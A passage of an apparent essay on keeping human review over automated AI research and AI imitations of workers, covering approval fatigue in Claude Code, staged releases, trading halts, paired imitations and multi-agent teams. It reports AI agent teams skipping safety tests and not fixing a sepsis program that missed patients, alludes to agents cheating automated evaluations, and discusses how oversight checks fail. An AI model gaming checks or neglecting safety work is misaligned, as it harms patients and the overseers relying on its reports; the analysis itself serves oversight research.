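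The automatic checks could also miss problems when nobody was cheating. The evaluators rejected a method if it clearly damaged a model's general abilities. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each method passed because its drop was within the margin of error for a test of that size. But it would be surprising if noise alone lowered all ten scores, and checking one method at a time can't reveal that pattern.

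The experiment also shows how quickly automated research can produce more than people can read. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper that a person could follow. One person spending an hour on each of 1,601 papers would need about 200 working days. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that would cost about $240,000. Running five agents for the full 48 hours on each of ten faults would cost $9,600, not counting the hardware for training. Checking everything would cost about 25 times as much as running the agents that produced it. Nobody had to check everything, because people could use the scores to pick out a few methods worth reading about.

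In an early trial closer to the cycle that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. An agent can't improve a score for a fault that nobody yet knows how to measure, and Chen and colleagues caution that their result covers only these ten faults and doesn't establish how well aligned the model is overall.

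### Research that people have to judge

Carlsmith expects some safety research to be hard to score this way. Researchers can check empirical work by repeating an experiment or testing a prediction, but often they can check conceptual work only by thinking about the argument, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement that way much weaker. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research can help by testing better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

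*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models judge which safety research is worth doing. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The resulting test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to tell from guessing.

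Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. But general ability doesn't seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents and both scored near chance on TASTE.

The results are sharply different for research that can be scored. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models planned a series of experiments for fixed research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. TasteVal supplies the problem and scores the answer, whereas TASTE requires a model to judge which problem and approach are worth pursuing before there are any results.

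*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to propose research based on the literature available in 2025. It then compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test rewards resemblance to human work, so a good idea that no person had thought of would score poorly.

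These systems are all general-purpose models working under instructions, and none imitates a particular researcher. Their results therefore show how fast and cheap automated research can be, but not how a faithful copy of a trusted person would perform.

TASTE hints that such a copy might lack the corrections that come from discussion. Before their discussions, the human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments that they made after discussion and felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues measured this against researchers in a different discussion, so the increase wasn't just partners giving way to each other. Some people discovered while talking that they had misread a proposal. Agreement doesn't prove that either side is right, and part of the increase came from leaving out uncertain judgments. Still, a copy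 that perfectly reproduced a researcher's first opinion would also reproduce her misreadings, and nobody would point them out unless the laboratory gave it a discussion partner.

### When advice becomes a decision

Carlsmith suggests that people could evaluate automated research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, so the research needn't wait for them. Other agents would then read it first. Suppose one agent proposes a flawed measure of honesty on Monday morning, and 500 others are using it by lunchtime. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such a flaw would spread into all later research that relies on the measure. But if the research hasn't yet affected anything outside the laboratory, the staff can discard it when they discover the flaw, and they lose only time and computing.

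The advice becomes more dangerous when people have to act on it before they can read it. A safety committee that receives 5,000 papers the week before a release will probably rely on a summary. If copies of the same researcher wrote both the papers and the summary, the committee is taking that researcher's word, even if every member signs the approval. A committee with ten papers from ten people could read and debate them all.

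An assessment can also become a decision even if everybody has read it. Suppose the developer will release the next agent if the estimated chance of scheming is below 1%. If the author treats the ten papers as independent, the estimate is about 0.1% and the developer releases the agent. Allowing for the shared theory raises the estimate to 17%, which would stop the release. Under this rule, the estimate works like the claims officer's instruction to pay. A single wrong assessment could lead the developer to release a dangerous system, whereas the officer's imitation has to decide thousands of claims before its ordinary mistakes add up to a disaster.

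## Can delay and review be restored without losing the speed?

The claims officer's slowness protected the insurer, though no one had planned it. For the same protection against her imitation's mistakes, the insurer has to build safeguards and give up some speed. How much speed it loses depends on what people still have to check.

### The price of checking everything

The officer decides 50 claims in an eight-hour day, so each takes her 9.6 minutes. Suppose she now reviews the imitation's decisions, and a review takes a tenth of that time. She can review 500 a day. However fast the imitation runs, output can't rise more than tenfold while every decision waits for her. More generally, if a review takes a fraction $r$ of the time a decision used to take, and people review a share $c$ of the decisions, output per person can rise by a factor of at most

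$$\frac{1}{cr}$$

To review all 50,000 claims a day at this pace, the insurer would need 100 reviewers. That is a tenth of the number of officers it would otherwise employ, so it might agree to hire them. But a reviewer who spends less than a minute on each claim may not catch many mistakes.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve its commands one by one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users review carelessly. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

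If the insurer's reviewers did no better than the testers, reading every file would reduce the harmful errors from 10 in 1,000 to 8.6. Real staff may do better, since the testers weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check to replace the requests. Still, the drop within a session suggests people tire of approving things, and the insurer would ask each reviewer for 500 approvals a day.

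Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, which suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. Many users already make the large decisions and leave the small ones to Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions. Each instruction from a user led to about ten actions on average, and people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

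### Checking a few decisions properly

Suppose the insurer picks 500 of the day's 50,000 files at random and has ten supervisors read them at the old pace of 50 each. If they catch 90% of the errors in those files, they stop only 4 or 5 of the day's 500 errors.

Random audits are more useful for finding patterns. If all 500 errors come from one misread clause, the supervisors have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them on the first day, and the insurer can then rerun every claim that depends on the clause. The same audit of a thousand officers would achieve less, because one officer's misreading is little evidence of how the other 999 read the clause.

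Audits do little about very rare errors. If the imitation sends one payment in a million to the wrong family, the ten supervisors would need about nine years on average to find the first case, and by then about 110 families would have lost their money. For errors like that, the insurer needs to have somebody approve the actions it can't undo before they are carried out.

Delay and review can be restored with little loss of speed when few decisions need a person's approval. If people had to approve only the 0.8% of agents' actions that Anthropic judged irreversible, and each approval took a tenth of the old decision time, output could be up to 1,250 times what it was when people made every decision. Insurance claims would be harder, because a wrong refusal can do lasting damage. If the officer refuses one claim in ten, her imitation refuses 5,000 a day, and the insurer needs 100 supervisors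 to read them properly.

Anthropic also estimated that about 80% of agents' actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

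Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, since this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits from that advice, but its experiment with the testers supports it.

### Putting the delay back

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025. According to InfoQ (2026), the first, on 18 November, disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare found the same weakness behind both outages. Its staff could change a setting across the whole network within seconds, so a wrong setting spread just as quickly.

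Cloudflare now releases most such changes in stages. A change first goes to a small part of the network, and software automatically reverses it if traffic suffers. If a program can't read a new settings file, it keeps using the last one that worked. In one system, customers on the free plan get changes first and the most critical customers get them last. That system still started more than 50 releases in a week.

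The work took Cloudflare more than six months. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that the December outage happened before staged release was ready. Safeguards can also slow releases once they are in place. In one of Cloudflare's release systems, every halt blocks all other changes until a person finds the cause.

The insurer could stage its 50,000 flood claims in the same way, releasing 50 decisions, then 500, then 5,000, then the rest, and waiting ten working days for complaints after each of the first three groups. Suppose a misread clause makes 1 decision in 100 wrong, and 1 wronged claimant in 10 complains. The first two groups will contain five or six wrong decisions and, more likely than not, draw no complaints. The third adds 50 more, so the insurer will almost certainly receive a complaint before it releases the last group. If it then corrects the error, about 55 claimants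 will have received a wrong decision instead of 500.

The job takes about 30 working days, compared with one day for the unrestrained imitation and four years for the officer. This keeps most of the time saved, but nearly nine in ten families have to wait six weeks for an answer.

An automatic alarm could react sooner than complaints. Suppose the officer normally refuses 10% of claims and the misreading raises this to 11%. The insurer sets the alarm to go off when refusals exceed the expected number by four standard deviations, so that it seldom does so by chance. After $n$ claims there are about $0.01n$ extra refusals, and the alarm goes off when

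$$0.01n = 4\sqrt{n \times 0.1 \times 0.9}$$

which gives $n = 14{,}400$. At the imitation's pace, that takes about two hours and 20 minutes, in which it wrongly refuses about 144 claims. If the decisions wait overnight before anyone receives them, the insurer can withdraw them all. However, a storm changes the mix of claims and could set off the alarm when nothing is wrong. The alarm would also stay silent if the imitation refused the wrong families at the usual rate.

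### Limits and halts in stock markets

American stock markets have used limits and automatic halts for over a decade. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to automatically check orders before they reach an exchange and reject any that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. A broker must control these checks itself, with limited exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify that they comply.

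To illustrate the danger, the SEC described a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A limit on the total value of orders would stop it sooner, even if nobody noticed the fault.

Brokers had to comply from July 2011, a year before Knight Capital's router failed, so the rule alone did not ensure that firms had working limits. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists faults that FINRA's examiners have found. Some firms set unreasonable limits or exempted certain kinds of order, and others checked each system separately but not the total. FINRA recommends that firms test whether their blocks work and have a supervisor review staff's reasons for releasing a blocked order.

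A British case shows that partial controls can limit the harm from an error without preventing it. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion but let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The trader could dismiss the pop-up warning without reading all of it, and the firm's monitoring was too slow. But the algorithm was designed to sell in portions over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order. That was still 24 times the intended amount, and some European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. A limit that rejected the whole order would have prevented both the mistaken sales and the fall in the indices.

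Exchanges also halt trading when a share's price moves too fast. They adopted the current system to deal with events like the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes (Federal Register, 2024). The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how it works. For most of the day, a large company's shares may trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of that band, or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, traders have 15 seconds to clear the orders at the limit. If they don't, trading stops for five minutes.

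In 2025, prices hit the limit 97,195 times, but trading stopped 10,763 times. In roughly nine cases out of ten, 15 seconds was enough to avoid a halt. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, but the number of halts doesn't measure how much harm they prevented.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared 1,513 halts on the Nasdaq exchange between 2010 and 2014 with similar price swings from before the halt rule took effect. Halts tended to break a run of rising or falling prices and helped traders settle on a new price. But prices also became more volatile and trading more expensive, both before a halt and for up to half an hour after it. One explanation is that traders who expect a halt rush to trade first. *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness* (Kim, Liu and Yang, 2013) found no such rush in China, where price limits reduced temporary volatility.

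Claims don't come in faster when a halt is near, so the insurer would probably avoid the rush that an approaching halt can cause on a stock exchange. It would also lack one advantage of an exchange, where prices give everyone a public measure of trouble every second.

### An imitation that asks when it is unsure

Another way to save a person's time is to have the imitation decide when to consult her. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the imitation starts with 531,441 candidate descriptions of how a travel agent chooses restaurants for her three clients. At one point in a run, the probability of one recommendation ranged from 11% to 44% across the candidates it still considered plausible, and it used the 11%. Gaps like this lead it to consult her.

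Clients ask for a restaurant in three-eighths of the 32,768 steps, or about 12,300 times. Consulting her on about 487 of these requests, roughly 4%, was enough to keep every client. If a consultation takes as long as an ordinary recommendation, she can serve about 25 times as many requests as before.

This arrangement protects clients from imperfect copying. An imitator with an exact model of how the agent chooses would have no disagreement to resolve, so it would never query her. If the agency had dismissed the colleague who used to check her bookings, her ordinary mistakes would then reach clients. The proof behind the method requires a fair environment, which excludes such a change.

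### A second opinion from a different imitation

The insurer could give every file to two imitations and send it to a person only when they disagree. If each is wrong with probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose each decision is simply to pay or refuse, each imitation is wrong in 1 case out of 100, and the staff settle every disagreement correctly. The result then depends on how different the second imitation is:

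| Second imitation | Correlation of errors | Errors that get through, per 1,000 | Disagreements a day, out of 50,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same officer, same errors | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Built on a different AI model | 0.59 | 5.9 | about 410 |
| Copy of a different officer | 0.2 | 2.1 | about 790 |
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.1 | 990 |

The 0.59 comes from the earlier study of models making numerical estimates, and the 0.2 is the middle of the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, so they may not hold for claims. The second row also assumes imperfect copying, because two perfect copies of the same officer would share her blind spots whichever models the engineers used.

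The extra computing is probably cheap compared with staff. For the copy of a different officer, 16 people could read the 790 disagreements at the old pace.

### Can the imitations supervise one another?

Machine review seems to work well in some settings. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with the testers, and it worked as well late in a session as early on. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI review largely replaced human review without a rise in the share of changes that engineers later undid. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

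Its check only has to block harmful actions, but agents that share a project have other work to do and may leave the checking to one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because with treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500, catching 95% of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

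With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. So a model's results on one task were a poor guide to how a team of its copies would do on another.

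Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. Each agent had its own part to finish, and no agent was responsible for checking whether the whole program was safe.

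Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only sometimes. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams back to about the single agent's level on the sepsis task, and on the news task for every model but one.

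The experiment used general-purpose agents from one company, none of which imitated a particular person. But the same model produced different results in different roles. This supports the objection to the perfect-imitation argument and suggests that an organization can repair some of the damage by assigning roles better. A safety lead ensures that decisions get checked, but if the lead is another copy of the claims officer, it will miss the officer's errors about flat roofs.

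### Could the new deployment be safer than the old office?

The insurer can test the imitation on old claims before release and record every input and output. If a new version does worse, the insurer can return to the old one within minutes, which it can't do with an officer who picks up a bad habit.

Software can also be used to apply lessons that people forget. After two outages, Cloudflare collected its engineering rules in one place, and AI reviewers now check all its code against them. One rule bans a programming shortcut that contributed to the November outage. The company says that if the rules had been in force earlier, they would have blocked the faulty code behind both outages before it was released.

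Suppose, for a rough estimate, that half of the imitation's errors come from misread clauses, and that the ten auditors find these and the engineers correct them. That leaves 5 errors per 1,000 decisions. The insurer then adds an equally good imitation of a different officer, and the two imitations' remaining errors correlate at 0.2. Both are wrong on the same claim about once in 1,000 cases, which matches the error rate of the officer and her supervisor together. They disagree on about 400 files a day, which eight people can read properly. Including the auditors, the insurer needs 18 people for 50,000 claims a day, where the old office would have needed 1,000 officers and 1,000 supervisors.

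With better numbers, the new arrangement could be safer than the old one. But by then the first imitation would no longer be a perfect copy, because the engineers would have corrected misreadings that the officer still makes. The low error rate would come from those corrections and from the 18 people, neither of which follows from the perfect-imitation argument.

The calculation also depends on whether somebody can recognise a wrong decision. Anthropic notes that software is comparatively easy to test, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. Old claims are a poor test if the office decided them under a faulty rule, because an imitation that repeats the fault will pass. A laboratory about to release a new kind of AI agent has no old cases of that kind to test its safety assessment on.

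The 18 auditors are also an obvious target for savings, especially after a year in which they have found little. The insurer could make them harder to remove by tying the software's speed to their work. If they hadn't finished Tuesday's 500 files, the software would make no payments on Wednesday.
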